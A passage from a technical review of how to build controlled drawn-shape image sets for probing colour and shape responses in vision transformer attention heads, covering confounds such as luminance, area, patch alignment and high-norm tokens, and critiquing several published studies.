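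In the 324-image design, the red (158, 0, 0), green (0, 89, 0) and blue (0, 0, 255) all have a luminance of about 0.072. The background greys have stored values of 40, 76 and 128, which give luminances of 0.021, 0.072 and 0.216. Each object is therefore lighter than one background, as light as another and darker than the third. If a head responds more strongly to red than to blue on all three backgrounds, neither luminance nor luminance contrast can explain the difference.

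Luminance measures how bright a colour looks to people, but a ViT receives the stored pixel values. The straight-line distance from the middle grey in those values is 209 units for the blue, 135 for the red and 108 for the green. A head that responds to any strong contrast with the background would therefore favour blue, even though all three colours have the same luminance. No single adjustment equalises every measure of brightness. It is safer to draw each colour at several brightness levels, so that some reds are brighter than some blues by any reasonable measure and others are darker, and to check that the head's preference persists.

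The same problem arises when colour changes in small steps. Savietto and colleagues drew a centred square in 100 colours evenly spaced in hue. If a program changes only the hue of fully saturated colours, luminance rises to 0.93 at yellow and falls to 0.07 at blue, so a peak in a head's response could reflect either hue or brightness. Tartaglini and Lepori's curve images also change in small steps, but they vary in alignment.

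### Object colour and background colour

Varying the background separately from the object can change the conclusion. In *Color in Visual-Language Models*, Arias, Baldrich and Vanrell (2025) combined 8 shapes with 11 background colours, and on each background they gave the object each of the other 10 colours. They drew every combination 500 times with different rotations, positions and sizes, making 440,000 images. CLIP then chose the colour word that best matched each image. The word was presented alone, in a sentence about the object's colour, or in a sentence about the background's colour. They classed white, grey and black as achromatic and the other eight colours as chromatic.

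| Background / object | Word alone: background's colour | Word alone: object's colour | Object sentence: correct | Background sentence: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Achromatic / achromatic | 63.80% | 35.96% | 73.69% | 70.88% |
| Achromatic / chromatic | 6.28% | 91.08% | 92.85% | 5.46% |
| Chromatic / achromatic | 99.74% | 0.19% | 0.15% | 99.95% |
| Chromatic / chromatic | 78.62% | 20.42% | 83.41% | 81.34% |

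With only chromatic shapes on white, grey and black backgrounds, the researchers would have found that CLIP names an object's colour correctly 93 per cent of the time. The other combinations show that when only one part of the picture is chromatic, CLIP picks that part almost regardless of the sentence. When both parts are chromatic or both are achromatic, the sentence matters, and CLIP usually attaches the colour to the right part.

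When the prompt was only a colour word and both the shape and the background were chromatic, CLIP mostly chose the background's colour. Arias and colleagues attribute this to the background's larger area, but CLIP could also prefer backgrounds regardless of their size. Telling these explanations apart would require shapes that cover more than half of the picture.

The four rows also contain different numbers of images. Only 6 of the 110 colour combinations are achromatic in both parts, which gives 24,000 images, while 56 are chromatic in both, which gives 224,000. An average over the whole set would mostly reflect the last row, so it is better to report the rows separately, as the researchers did.

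The rule that an object never has its background's colour also links the two colours, because an object on a red background cannot be red. This link is weak and hardly matters with 11 colours. With only red and blue, however, every red object would be on blue and every blue object on red, so object colour and background colour could not be separated. The 324-image design avoids this by using greys for the backgrounds and chromatic colours for the objects.

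Arias and colleagues also made a set of 495,000 images showing colour names written in letters of a different colour. On a white background, CLIP chose the written colour in 81.11 per cent of cases and the colour of the letters in 16.72 per cent. They also found neurons that responded to the same colour whether it was named by the word, used for the letters or used for the background. Unexpectedly, these neurons were in shallow layers.

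None of these results is about attention heads in a ViT. The CLIP version that Arias and colleagues examined has an image encoder resembling ResNet, a convolutional network that slides small filters over an image. The set could be used unchanged on a ViT, but each of the 11 colours has a single fixed RGB value, so hue and brightness do not vary independently.

### Area and edge length

A circle 48 pixels across covers about 1,810 pixels. A square 48 pixels wide covers 2,304, so a head that responds only to the amount of colour would distinguish the two. A square with the circle's area has sides of about 42.5 pixels, but its perimeter is about 170 pixels against the circle's 151. An equilateral triangle with the same area has a perimeter of about 194. No square or triangle can match a circle in both area and perimeter, because a circle has the shortest perimeter of any shape with a given area.

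Drawing two versions of the set avoids this problem. In one, the circle and square have equal areas, and the square's perimeter is 13 per cent longer. In the other, they have equal perimeters, and the square, now 37.7 pixels wide, covers 21 per cent less area. If a head responds more to squares in both versions, neither area nor perimeter alone can explain the preference, because the areas are equal in the first version and the perimeters are equal in the second.

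Chung and Kim used 37 pixels for both the circle's radius and half the square's width, so the square covers 5,476 pixels, 27 per cent more than the circle's roughly 4,300. This may matter for one of their control tests, which measured whether an encoder's output could be used to tell if two differently coloured pictures had the same shapes in the same places. About half of the "different" pairs swapped the two shapes, and the rest replaced one of them. Five encoders tied for the highest score, 75.0 per cent, which is about what an encoder would get if it detected every replacement and missed every swap. Replacing a circle with a square changes the total coloured area, while a swap doesn't, so sensitivity to area alone might be enough for this score.

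If a confound can't be removed, the researcher can at least measure it. *When to Call an Apple Red* (2026) compares drawings of everyday objects with 225 pictures of simple shapes (25 outlines in nine colours). The object drawings necessarily had more internal lines, so the researchers measured the share of non-white pixels inside each outline before colouring it and confirmed that the objects were denser. Any difference in how a model treats the two groups could therefore come from line density as well as familiarity with the object.

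### Position and the patch grid

In the 324-image design, every object appears in every position, so a head's preference for the centre cancels out in each pair. The position of a shape relative to the patch borders is easier to overlook. With 16-pixel patches, a square 32 pixels wide covers exactly 4 patches when it lines up with the grid. If the square is moved 8 pixels right and 8 down, it overlaps 9 patches, covering all of one, half of each of four others and a quarter of each of the remaining four.

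A person would hardly notice the shift, but it can greatly change the measurement. If a head spread its attention evenly over 197 tokens, the patches that contain some of the square would receive a total of 0.020 in the first case and 0.046 in the second, so a researcher who adds up the weights on all these patches would see the response more than double. Multiplying each patch's weight by the fraction of the patch that the object covers removes this error. The model's input still differs, however, because eight of the nine tokens now mix object and background.

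In *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024) controlled for the patch grid when they drew their images. They made 256 objects from 16 shapes and 16 colours and kept each one inside a block of four patches, or inside one patch for models with 32-pixel patches. The objects were about 28 pixels wide in a 32-pixel block, which left room to shift them randomly by a few pixels without crossing the block's border. They also varied the colour of every pixel slightly, with new values for each image. Two red objects therefore never had identical pixels, so a model could not compare them by checking a single pixel.

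Lepori and colleagues knew exactly which patches belonged to each object, so they could measure how much of the attention from an object's patches stayed inside that object. They did this for every head over 1,000 images, using models they had trained further to judge whether two objects are the same. In CLIP's ViT-B/16, attention stayed mostly within the object for most heads in the first half of the layers and went mostly elsewhere for most later heads. On realistic renderings of 3D objects on a table, attention within and between objects peaked in the same layers as on the shape images.

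Aligning shapes with patch borders restricts their sizes and positions. In a grid of 14 by 14 patches, an aligned shape can be centred if it is two or four patches wide, but not if it is three. Aligned drawings also cannot show whether the head responds in the same way to objects that cross patch borders, as nearly all objects in photographs do. A second set with random shifts can test this, provided both pictures in each pair get the same shift.

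### Orientation and mirror symmetry

An upright square, unlike a circle, looks different when rotated. Its edges run in only two directions, both parallel to the patch borders, so a head that responds to vertical edges could be mistaken for a square detector. Drawing the square at many angles makes it possible to tell the two apart. Rotation also changes how many patches the square covers, because a square with 42.5-pixel sides is 60 pixels across when rotated 45 degrees. The researcher should therefore use the same angles for every shape, and still has to correct for patch coverage.

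Reflection is a useful test only if the mirror image differs from the original. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) tests whether a CLIP ViT trained to judge whether two objects are the same treats an object and its mirror image as different. On irregular outlines, accuracy fell from 99.6 to 77.1 per cent when the "different" objects were mirror images. On two other sets it fell from about 97 to about 52 per cent, close to guessing, because the model called nearly every pair the same. The researchers left out a fourth set because many of its shapes were symmetrical, so "same" would have been the right answer for those shapes.

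Faramarzi, Lamb and Rish (2026) included a symmetrical shape in a test of this kind in *When Geometry Aligns*. They gave a ViT-B/16 images of stripes, diagonal gradients and round blobs, each in its original form and flipped left to right. For one head, they compared the attention maps for the original and flipped images by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two maps have the same pattern.

| Pattern | 4 × 4 grid | 8 × 8 grid |
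|---|---|---|
| Horizontal stripes | 0.570 | 0.548 |
| Vertical stripes | 0.581 | 0.523 |
| Diagonal gradient | 0.624 | 0.650 |
| Round blob | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Symmetry explains the whole of the blob result, though Faramarzi and colleagues concluded that the head's attention responds more consistently to patterns without a direction than to directional ones. A centred round blob is its own mirror image, so flipping the picture changes neither the picture nor its attention map. Any head would score 1.000, including one with random weights.

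Horizontal stripes do not change when the picture is flipped left to right, so by the same argument they should also have scored 1.000. Yet both stripe orientations scored between 0.52 and 0.58. The published description does not explain this discrepancy. The stripes may have contained noise, or the procedure may have differed from the description. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the stripe scores are not a sound comparison for the blob.

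The gradient's score is also hard to interpret, because Faramarzi and colleagues did not flip the second map back before comparing it with the first. If a head follows the pattern perfectly, its attention moves to the mirrored place, so the two maps differ. A head that attends to the same place in every picture would score close to 1, even though it does not follow the pattern. They do flip the features back for their main measure of stability in the same paper.

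A better test would use a shape with no mirror symmetry, such as a flag on a pole, placed away from the centre. The researcher would flip the picture, flip the resulting map back, and compare it with the map of the unflipped picture. The score also needs a baseline from pairs of unrelated pictures. Attention weights are never negative, so even maps of different pictures can have a fairly high cosine similarity.

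### From the drawing to the model's input

Drawing programs usually smooth edges by giving boundary pixels a mixture of the object's and the background's colours. For a circle 48 pixels across, this affects about 190 pixels, roughly a tenth of its area. An upright square whose sides fall on whole pixels has no mixed pixels, so a head could distinguish the two shapes by the blended colours. With smoothing turned off, the edges still differ, because the circle has a staircase edge and the square has straight ones. Offsetting the square by a fraction of a pixel, or rotating it slightly, gives both shapes blended edges.

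Resizing can undo the alignment between shapes and patches. Chung and Kim use a common routine that enlarges each image to 256 by 256 pixels and then keeps the central 224 by 224. If a drawing is 224 pixels wide, this makes everything in it one seventh larger and cuts off the outer 14 pixels on each side. A 32-pixel square in the centre that covered exactly 4 patches becomes about 37 pixels wide and touches 16. Drawing at the model's input size and skipping both steps avoids the problem.

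Finally, the software normalises the colours by scaling the stored values to between 0 and 1, subtracting an average for each channel and dividing by the channel's standard deviation. For ImageNet, the averages are 0.485, 0.456 and 0.406 for red, green and blue, and the standard deviations are 0.229, 0.224 and 0.225. A neutral grey of 128 becomes 0.07, 0.21 and 0.43, so it reaches the model with a slight excess of blue. A slightly brownish grey background, (124, 116, 104), becomes zero in all three channels. Chung and Kim applied the ImageNet values to all 26 encoders. CLIP's own normalisation uses slightly different averages and larger standard deviations, so the ImageNet values raise the contrast of every drawing by about a fifth for CLIP. This affects red and blue circles alike, but it could change how strongly a head responds to either.

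All these steps happen after the program has drawn the picture, so the researcher should check the coloured area, patches touched, average brightness and contrast in the model's final input, separately for each value of the tested property. Training a small classifier on these measurements alone is a stricter check. If it can tell the red pictures from the blue ones by their area or brightness, the set still contains a confound that a head could also respond to.

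## How plain backgrounds and unfamiliar images affect attention

A drawing with balanced colours, areas and positions can still mislead, because a plain background changes the attention calculation. If a drawing shows a 32-pixel square aligned with the patch grid on flat grey, 192 of the 196 patches are identical except for their position embeddings. If a first-layer head weights two of these background patches differently, the difference therefore comes only from their positions. In later layers, background tokens may also contain information about the square that earlier heads copied into them.

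### How much attention a small shape receives

With even attention, the square's four patches receive 4/196, or about 2 per cent, of the attention that goes to patches. To receive more, they need higher scores than the background. Suppose each of them has the score s and each background patch has the score b. Softmax then gives the square a share of

4eˢ / (4eˢ + 192eᵇ)

The share is one half when 4eˢ equals 192eᵇ, so s must exceed b by ln(48), or about 3.9. These scores already include the division by √d, which is 8 in ViT-Base, so the dot product of query and key must be about 31 higher for the square than for the background.

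A lead of 2 gives each of the square's patches 7.4 times the weight of a background patch, yet the square as a whole receives only 13 per cent. Larger shapes get much more with the same lead:

| Patches filled | Even share | Share with a lead of 1 | Share with a lead of 2 | Lead needed for half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 1.4% | 3.7% | 5.3 |
| 4 | 2.0% | 5.4% | 13.3% | 3.9 |
| 16 | 8.2% | 19.5% | 39.6% | 2.4 |
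| 36 | 18.4% | 38.0% | 62.4% | 1.5 |

Comparing squares by their total share of attention makes the head seem to prefer large ones, even though it scores the patches of all the squares alike. Dividing each total by the square's even share, which is what it would get if attention were spread equally over all patches, makes the head seem to prefer small squares instead. With a score lead of 2 over the background patches, the 4-patch square gets 6.5 times its even share and the 16-patch square gets 4.9 times.

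A better measure is the average weight of the shape's patches divided by the average weight of the background patches. The natural logarithm of this ratio equals the lead, so a lead of 2 gives a ratio of 7.4 whatever the shape's size. The class token's weight doesn't affect the ratio, because softmax divides all the weights by the same total. Real heads may score a shape's rim and interior differently, so a comparison of sizes should also report the two separately.

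### When only position differs

If a head adds 1 to the score of the 16 central patches, whatever they contain, a square on the middle four receives 4.9 per cent of the attention, 2.4 times its even share, although the head does not respond to the square. In a photograph, differences in content would partly obscure this pattern. A plain background has no such differences, so the extra attention looks like a response to the centred shape.

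Some models carry much more position information than others. In *What DINO saw*, Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict a patch's position from its final token. They used 100 microscope images with no preferred direction, fitted each probe on about 2.5 per cent of the patches and tested it on the rest. For DINOv2, the probes explained 80 per cent or more of the variation in position. Some individual token components rose steadily across the image regardless of its content. They found this bias in all the DINO models they tested and in an MAE, but much less of it in CLIP and in supervised ViTs. They measured tokens rather than heads, but plenty of position information is clearly available to a head in DINOv2.

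In *Denoising Vision Transformers*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2024) gave DINOv2 an input of zeros. ImageNet normalisation turns a plain brownish-grey image into this input, so the test is equivalent to showing the model a drawing with no shape. The output was far from uniform, and its patterns closely resembled those the model produced for a photograph of a cat. A DINOv2 trained without position embeddings did not produce these patterns. In a video, the patterns stayed in place while the scene changed. The researchers judged the resemblance by eye, but together the three observations are convincing evidence that position embeddings are a source of the patterns.

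### High-norm tokens and registers

Background patches can also attract attention for a reason other than their position in the grid. In many ViTs, attention maps show a few bright spots on empty background. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet et al., 2023) traced these spots to high-norm tokens, which are patch tokens whose vectors are about ten times as long as the others. In the largest DINOv2 model, most token vectors had lengths below 100, while 2.37 per cent exceeded the paper's cut-off of 150. The long vectors emerged around layer 15 of 40, on patches that closely resembled their four neighbours.

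These high-norm tokens had lost much of the information about their own patch. A probe identified the position of 22.8 per cent of them, compared with 41.7 per cent of ordinary tokens. But when the researchers trained a classifier to name aircraft types from a single patch token, it was right 79.1 per cent of the time with a high-norm token and 17.1 per cent with an ordinary one. They concluded that the model reuses patches that contain little information of their own, using them to store information about the whole image.

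Their remedy was to add registers, which are extra learned tokens that do not correspond to any patch. When they trained DINOv2, OpenCLIP (a public reimplementation of CLIP) and the supervised model DeiT-III with registers, the high-norm patch tokens disappeared. One register was enough to clean up the attention maps, though they used four in their main experiments.

Almost all the patches in a flat drawing match their neighbours. In a grid of 196 patches, a 2.37 per cent share of high-norm tokens is four or five tokens, about as many as the 32-pixel square fills. One such token with an attention score 5 higher than that of an ordinary background patch receives as much weight as 148 background patches. It would cut the square's share of attention from 13.3 to 8.0 per cent even though the square's own score stayed the same. If a red square and a blue one caused different numbers of high-norm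 tokens to form, the head's weights on the two squares would differ even if it scored red and blue alike.

All of this is an inference, because Darcet and colleagues studied photographs rather than drawn shapes on flat backgrounds, and the later experiments on which neurons produce high-norm tokens and which models have them also used photographs. The closest evidence comes from Yang and colleagues' test with a blank input, which concerns position. A flat drawing might produce more high-norm tokens than a photograph because more of its patches qualify, or it might produce the usual number in places that depend on position.

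### Which neurons produce them, and in which models

In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) looked for where unusually long patch tokens arise in the network. Using 1,000 ImageNet photographs, they recorded the length (norm) of the longest patch token after each step of OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16. The length jumped after the MLP in layer 6. Fewer than 10 neurons there were consistently very active on the affected patches. In DINOv2-Large, the jump came in layer 17, with fewer than 25 such neurons.

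They then copied each of these neurons' highest activation to one chosen patch and set the neuron's activation to zero everywhere else. The high norm and the class token's attention both moved to that patch. Doing the same with random neurons had little effect. Moving the activations to an extra blank token, a "test-time register", left OpenCLIP's ImageNet accuracy at 71.3 per cent, whereas deleting them lowered it by about 20 per cent. So the model needs these activations, but they don't have to be on a patch.

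The researchers also moved high-norm tokens onto written words that misled CLIP about the object in a photograph. The rate at which the words misled CLIP fell from 50.5 to 7.5 per cent, which suggests that a patch's content is largely lost once its token becomes high-norm. This raises a second worry about drawings. The interior of a large plain circle is as uniform as the background, and information about the circle could be lost if a high-norm token formed there.

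Wang, Zhang and Salzmann (2024), in *SINDER*, give a different account of DINOv2's artefacts, tracing them to the leading left singular vector of the network's weights, which is roughly the output direction that the weights amplify most. The two accounts may be compatible, since a few neurons could trigger the effect and the weights could determine its direction.

Size alone does not predict which models are affected. Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, repeated the 2023 experiments with more models and 5,000 ImageNet photographs. They confirmed the main results for the largest DINOv2, but also found high-norm tokens in several small models:

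| Model | High-norm patch tokens |
|---|---|
| DINO | None |
| DINOv2-Small and DINOv2-Base | None |
| DINOv2-Large | From layer 17 on, according to Jiang and colleagues; hard to see in the final layer |
| DINOv2-giant | Yes |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | Yes, from layer 6 on |
| DeiT-III, including small versions | Yes |

In DINOv2-Large, Baxevanakis and colleagues found patches that received a lot of attention but did not have unusually long final vectors. They concluded that high attention and high norm (vector length) are separate phenomena. Measuring the final vectors may explain part of the mismatch, because Jiang and colleagues found that the longest vectors in this model shrink again in the last layer.

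In *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, Shi, Yu and Yang (2026) argue that high norms are not the root cause. They took photographs with one labelled object, found the patch token most similar to the class token, and checked whether it lay inside the object's box. The token was inside the box in 42.7 per cent of images for a supervised ViT and 41.5 per cent for one with registers, against 68.4 per cent for a convolutional network. DINO scored only about 45 per cent, although it has no high-norm tokens.

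Their explanation, "lazy aggregation", is that training rewards a correct summary of the whole image, and the model can easily spread information about the object over the many background patches. Limiting every layer of a small ViT to attention within local windows raised the score from 50.1 to 59.8 per cent, but lowered classification accuracy from 72.3 to 63.9 per cent. The higher score supports the explanation, though similarity to the class token is a different measure from attention weight. If they are right, drawings are an extreme case, because nearly the whole picture is background.

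Researchers also disagree about what high-norm tokens contain. *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (2025) reports that the highest-norm register token is almost the same for every image, with an average cosine similarity of 0.9989, yet still carries information about the particular image. Layer normalisation, a rescaling step before attention, shortens such vectors and changes the balance of their components, so small differences between them can still matter. Because of this rescaling, a high norm alone does not guarantee that a token receives attention.

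*Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) proposes that high-norm tokens mainly hold background and texture, while registers hold more information about objects. The evidence comes from a language model's captions of the patches on which features were most active. High-norm tokens sit on background patches anyway, so captions about background are partly to be expected. The features grouped similarly when projected into CLIP's vector space, which makes the result somewhat more credible.

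The practical risk in testing a colour head is that a background token may encode the circle's colour. The head could then attend to an empty corner and still copy "red" into its output. Attention weights alone would not show this, so the researcher should also measure the head's output.

### Checks for a set of drawings

The simplest check is to use a blank image for each background colour, with the same background and no shape. The researcher computes the logarithm of the ratio between the attention weights on the patches where the shape would go and those on the rest, then subtracts it from the value for the image with the shape. For the head that favours the centre, the value is about 0.9 in both images, so the difference is about zero.

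Yang and colleagues describe a ViT's output as a sum of three parts: one that depends on content, one on position and one on both. Subtracting the blank image removes only the second, so some of position's effect remains. A head that responds to red only near the centre would pass the blank-image check, and only moving the shape would show that its response depends on position. If the head responds to the shape everywhere, its extra weight should follow the shape to all nine positions of the 324-image design.

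Normalisation turns one brownish grey into zeros, so background pixels of that colour contribute nothing that varies with colour. A result on that background alone may not hold on a darker or lighter one. Using several greys tests this, but it doesn't test backgrounds that vary within an image.

To make the background less uniform, the researcher can add fine random noise to every pixel, using new values for each patch and keeping the average brightness the same. The noise should cover the shape too, or the shape will stand out as the only smooth area. If a head's preference for the red circle remains, it does not depend on a plain background. The cause is less certain if the preference disappears, because high-norm tokens may have moved or the noise may have disturbed the head's response to colour.

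Inspecting the token norms helps to decide between these explanations. The length of every token after every layer shows whether a separate group of very long vectors exists. The cut-off depends on the model: Jiang and colleagues used 75 for OpenCLIP and 150 for DINOv2. Baxevanakis and colleagues took the longest 2 per cent instead, which labels some tokens as outliers even in a model that has none. Once the researcher has marked the long tokens, two comparisons are worth making:

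- The ratio between shape and background, with and without the marked tokens, shows how much they affect the result.
- The positions of the marked tokens in the red and blue versions of each drawing show whether colour changes where they form.

Checking norms will not reveal every problem. Yang and colleagues found similar artefacts in small models without extreme norms, and weak artefacts in DINOv2 with registers. The background patches that receive the most attention are therefore also worth examining.

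Finally, an experimenter can run the same drawings through a model with registers and one without. DINOv2 is available in both versions, but they were trained separately, so heads with the same number do not correspond. The test-time register leaves the weights unchanged, so the experimenter can compare the same head with and without it.

### Images unlike the training data

A head may also not respond because the model handles drawings badly. In *Geometry-Aware CLIP Retrieval via Local Cross-Modal Alignment and Steering*, Prakash, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) tested CLIP on pictures of three coloured shapes on white. Six shapes and seven colours give 13,244 possible combinations. Given a caption such as "blue circle, green star, red pentagon", CLIP ranked the right picture first in only 3.5 per cent of cases, and among the first ten in 21.3 per cent. The paper's baseline figures for a second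 model, SigLIP, are identical to CLIP's on every measure. They look like a copying error, so they add no support.

These poor scores do not show that CLIP fails to detect the shapes. Guessing among 13,244 pictures would succeed 0.008 per cent of the time, so 3.5 per cent is more than 400 times better than chance. When the researchers fitted a linear map from text vectors to image vectors, leaving the image encoder unchanged, the right picture came first in 72.3 per cent of cases. Some of this gain could come from fitting and testing on the same pictures, but a linear map could hardly do so well if the pictures' vectors were nearly alike. Much of the failure therefore comes from matching three-object captions to pictures. For single shapes, matching worked perfectly when the researchers paired all the pictures and captions at once.

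Prakash and colleagues compared the distances between captions in CLIP's text space with the distances between the matching pictures. The two sets of distances had a correlation of 0.71 for triangles of different colours, but −0.21 for circles. Colours that are close together in the text space can therefore be far apart in CLIP's representations of circle pictures. Reading a head's output through texts such as "a red circle" may miss colour information that a probe trained on drawings would find.

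If a head doesn't respond to colour in the drawings, the result is easier to interpret when the researcher has first checked whether the whole model can tell the colours apart. In CLIP, the researcher can check whether the red drawings match "a red circle" better than "a blue circle". In DINO, the researcher has to use a probe on the final class token instead. If the model can't tell the colours apart, the head's lack of response is little evidence about its role in photographs. But when colour information does reach the model's output, the lack of response is better evidence that this head doesn't carry it.

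### Training small models on shapes

Training a model on drawings from the start is one way to avoid the problem of unfamiliar images. Joseph and colleagues' Prisma toolkit includes small ViTs trained to classify the three shapes in dSprites, a collection of computer-drawn figures that vary in six independent factors. The models have one to four layers, and each size comes with and without MLPs. The smallest has eight attention heads. Researchers can compare versions saved during training to see when a head takes on its role.

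Drawn shapes are the normal input for a four-layer model trained on them, and the model has few enough heads to test them all. But the training task limits what the heads can learn. The standard dSprites figures are white on black, so a model trained on them has no reason to distinguish red from blue. Even a version with coloured shapes would show only how heads behave after training on a few shapes and colours. CLIP learned from far more varied images, and its heads may specialise quite differently. A four-layer model may also lack high-norm tokens, in which case it can't show how they affect a larger model.

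Lepori and colleagues trained existing models further on a task with drawn shapes. This makes the drawings familiar, but it can also change the attention heads being studied.

Small models are more useful for testing the method itself. A researcher could train one model to sort images of shapes by colour and another to sort the same images by shape, then run the full procedure on both. If both models appear to have equally strong colour heads, the procedure needs fixing before anyone applies it to CLIP.

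## Testing a head for colour

Two studies from 2023 tested whether attention in full-sized ViTs responds to colour, one using smooth gradients and the other rows of small shapes.

### The hue head in AttentionViz

*AttentionViz* (Yeh, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presented an interactive tool that plots a head's queries and keys from many images together. One of the models studied was a ViT with 12 layers of 12 heads. It used 32-pixel patches, so each image gives 49 patch tokens and a class token. The plot for each head shows ten images, or 500 tokens, with a query and a key for each token, which makes 1,000 points.

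Each query or key has 64 components, and the tool projects them onto two or three dimensions. For the colour experiment, the researchers used principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the vectors vary most. Ideally, each query then lies close to the keys that receive most of its attention. But attention depends on dot products rather than distances, so the tool first makes two adjustments that bring the two into line without changing any attention weight:

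- It adds one fixed vector to all the keys, so that queries and keys have the same average. This adds the same amount to all of a query's scores, and softmax cancels it. Scores of 7, 6 and 5 give the same weights as 2, 1 and 0.
- It multiplies all the queries by a number c and divides all the keys by c, which leaves the dot products unchanged. The researchers chose c so that distance tracked dot product as closely as possible.

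On photographs, the rank correlation between distance and dot product averaged −0.873 for this model, so closeness is a good but imperfect guide to attention.

Yeh and colleagues looked for heads that respond to colour by giving the model synthetic colour gradients and black-to-white gradients in all orientations, then browsing the plots of all the heads. One head arranged the black-and-white patches by brightness, and another arranged the colourful patches by hue. Heatmaps for single patches agreed with the plots, showing that a patch attended most to patches of the same brightness or colour. Using images of waves, the researchers also found a head that sorted patches by the spacing and angle of their stripes.

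### Colour and place in a gradient

In a gradient that runs from left to right, all seven patches in a column have the same colour. A head that attends to its own column therefore produces the same heatmap as a head that matches colours. Yeh and colleagues found heads in layers 3 and 4 of this model whose patches attend to everything in the same row or column. Turning the gradient by 90 degrees separates the two explanations, because each column then contains seven different colours. Only a colour-matching head would switch to its row.

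Turning the gradient does less to rule out a head that attends to nearby patches. In a left-to-right gradient, two of the central patch's eight neighbours have the same colour as it and six are one column away, so the neighbours differ from it by 0.75 colour steps on average, compared with 1.75 for all 48 other patches. Both averages stay the same when the gradient turns. Four heads in layers 1 and 2 of this model are local in this way, attending to the next patch on the left, on the right, above or below.

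The scatterplots are better evidence against this objection than the heatmaps. Patches of similar colour clustered together wherever they had been in the original images. If the hue head used only position, an orange patch from the top of one image would lie far from an orange patch at the bottom of another. The head could still combine colour with closeness. A simple test would be to shuffle the 49 squares of a gradient, so that neighbouring patches are no more alike than distant ones.

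However, any head whose queries retain colour might show some order by hue, because these images vary in little besides colour and position, and PCA selects the directions of greatest variation. It matters more whether queries lie close to keys of the same hue. With random weights, the queries and the keys could each be in order of hue but along unrelated directions. The heatmaps suggest that the trained head matches queries to keys of the same hue.

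Yeh and colleagues did not report how much more attention a patch gives to its own hue than to others, or compare the two heads with those of an untrained network. They also picked the heads from 144 by looking at the same kind of image that illustrates the finding. The description gives no colour values, so the hue gradients may also have varied in luminance. The plots leave out the value vectors, so they do not show what either head passes on. One expert the researchers interviewed doubted the projections in general, asking, "How do I know if I can trust what I see?" The researchers call the tool exploratory, and the two heads are best treated as good candidates for a test.

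### Two groups of shapes

Mehrani and Tsotsos (2023), in *Self-attention in Vision Transformers Performs Perceptual Grouping, Not Attention*, put a number on grouping by colour. They drew images of 224 by 224 pixels with four rows of small figures, such as stars, triangles and ellipses. Two groups of figures alternated from row to row and differed in one property: hue, saturation, lightness, shape, orientation or size. With 100 images per property, one version of the set had 600 images, and there were three versions:

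- Each figure fitted inside a single 16-pixel patch.
- Each figure was up to 32 pixels wide and centred on a patch, with figures on every other patch.
- Each figure was up to 37 pixels wide, and the whole block of figures was in the middle of the image, regardless of the patch grid.

The researchers ran the images through eleven networks from five families: ViT, DeiT, BEiT, Swin (which limits attention to shifting windows) and CvT (which adds convolutions). In each layer they recorded the output of the attention module, meaning all the heads together. This output has many channels, each with one number per token. They rescaled every channel to run from 0 to 1, then calculated two measures. A₁ and A₂ are the channel's average values on the figures of the two groups, and B is its average on the background:

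grouping index = |A₁ − A₂| / (A₁ + A₂)

figure-background ratio = the larger of A₁/B and A₂/B

If the group averages are 0.6 and 0.4, the index is 0.2/1.0 = 0.2. With a background average of 0.3, the ratio is 0.6/0.3 = 2. An index of 0 means the channel has the same average for both groups, and an index of 1 means its average is zero for one of them. The researchers left out channels that were zero on both groups. For the ratio, they also left out channels that were zero on the background. They averaged each measure over the remaining channels of a layer.

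In the base ViT, the mean index was above 0.2 in every layer for all six properties. The values were similar across properties, except that hue exceeded 0.6 in the first layer. The figure-background ratio was above 1 in every layer but fell steeply with depth, so later layers distinguished less between figures and background. The other networks also had indices clearly above 0, except in the first layer of the BEiT models and of one Swin model, and in the last layer of the CvT models. For DeiT-Base, the index was similar in all three versions of the images, which suggests that the position of figures on the patch grid mattered little. Mehrani and Tsotsos concluded that attention modules group figures by similarity.

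### What an index of 0.2 can mean

The index can't be negative, so chance differences between the groups don't cancel out when the researcher averages over channels. Suppose a channel contains only noise, and the two group averages vary independently around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The expected size of their difference is then about 0.11, and so is the expected index. With a standard deviation of 0.18, the expected index would be about 0.2.

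The figure-background ratio has the same problem because it uses the larger of two numbers. If the background average is also 0.5, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 gives an expected ratio of about 1.11. Rescaling increases the effect of noise on both measures because it stretches even a nearly constant channel to the full range from 0 to 1.

Row position can also produce an index of 0.2. Suppose a channel has values of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 on the four rows, from top to bottom. The group on the first and third rows averages 0.4, and the group on the second and fourth averages 0.6. The index is then 0.2, although the channel contains no information about colour or any other property of the figures.

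Mehrani and Tsotsos compare the index only with 0 and give no baseline for noise or position. One possible baseline is a set of images in which all the figures are identical, with the odd and even rows still counted as two groups. Any index these images produce comes from the layout, so only the excess over it can be evidence of grouping. Without that comparison, values just above 0.2 don't show that the modules respond to the tested properties.

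The first-layer result for hue is better supported. The images for all six properties had the same layout, so neither row position nor ordinary noise easily explains why hue scored so much higher than the other properties. But a high index does not necessarily mean that patches of the same colour attend to one another. The raw pixels of an image with red and blue figures already have an index of 1 in the red channel, because the red figures have the value 1 there and the blue figures 0. A head in which every patch attends only to itself would preserve this difference without moving any information between patches. Yeh and colleagues found such a head in the first layer of their ViT, where the query and key matrices had a correlation of 0.94. The hue result is therefore better evidence that the module's output contains colour information than that its heads match colours.

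### Why the index does not identify a head

The journal version, *Self-attention in vision transformers performs perceptual grouping, not attention* (2023), describes the attention module's output as the heads' results joined end to end, which in a base ViT gives 768 channels, 64 from each head. In a standard ViT, another matrix then mixes these channels, so each final channel is a weighted sum over all 12 heads. Averaging 64 channels at a time would therefore give an index for each head only if the recordings came from before this matrix.

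Averaging over all the channels hides the differences between heads in either case. A module in which one head has an index of 0.86 and the other eleven have 0.14 has a mean of 0.20, the same as a module in which all twelve have 0.20. The first module contains a strong candidate for a colour head, while the second may contain none. The published index describes a whole layer, so a researcher who wants to examine one head has to repeat the calculation on that head's output alone.

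### The odd-one-out test

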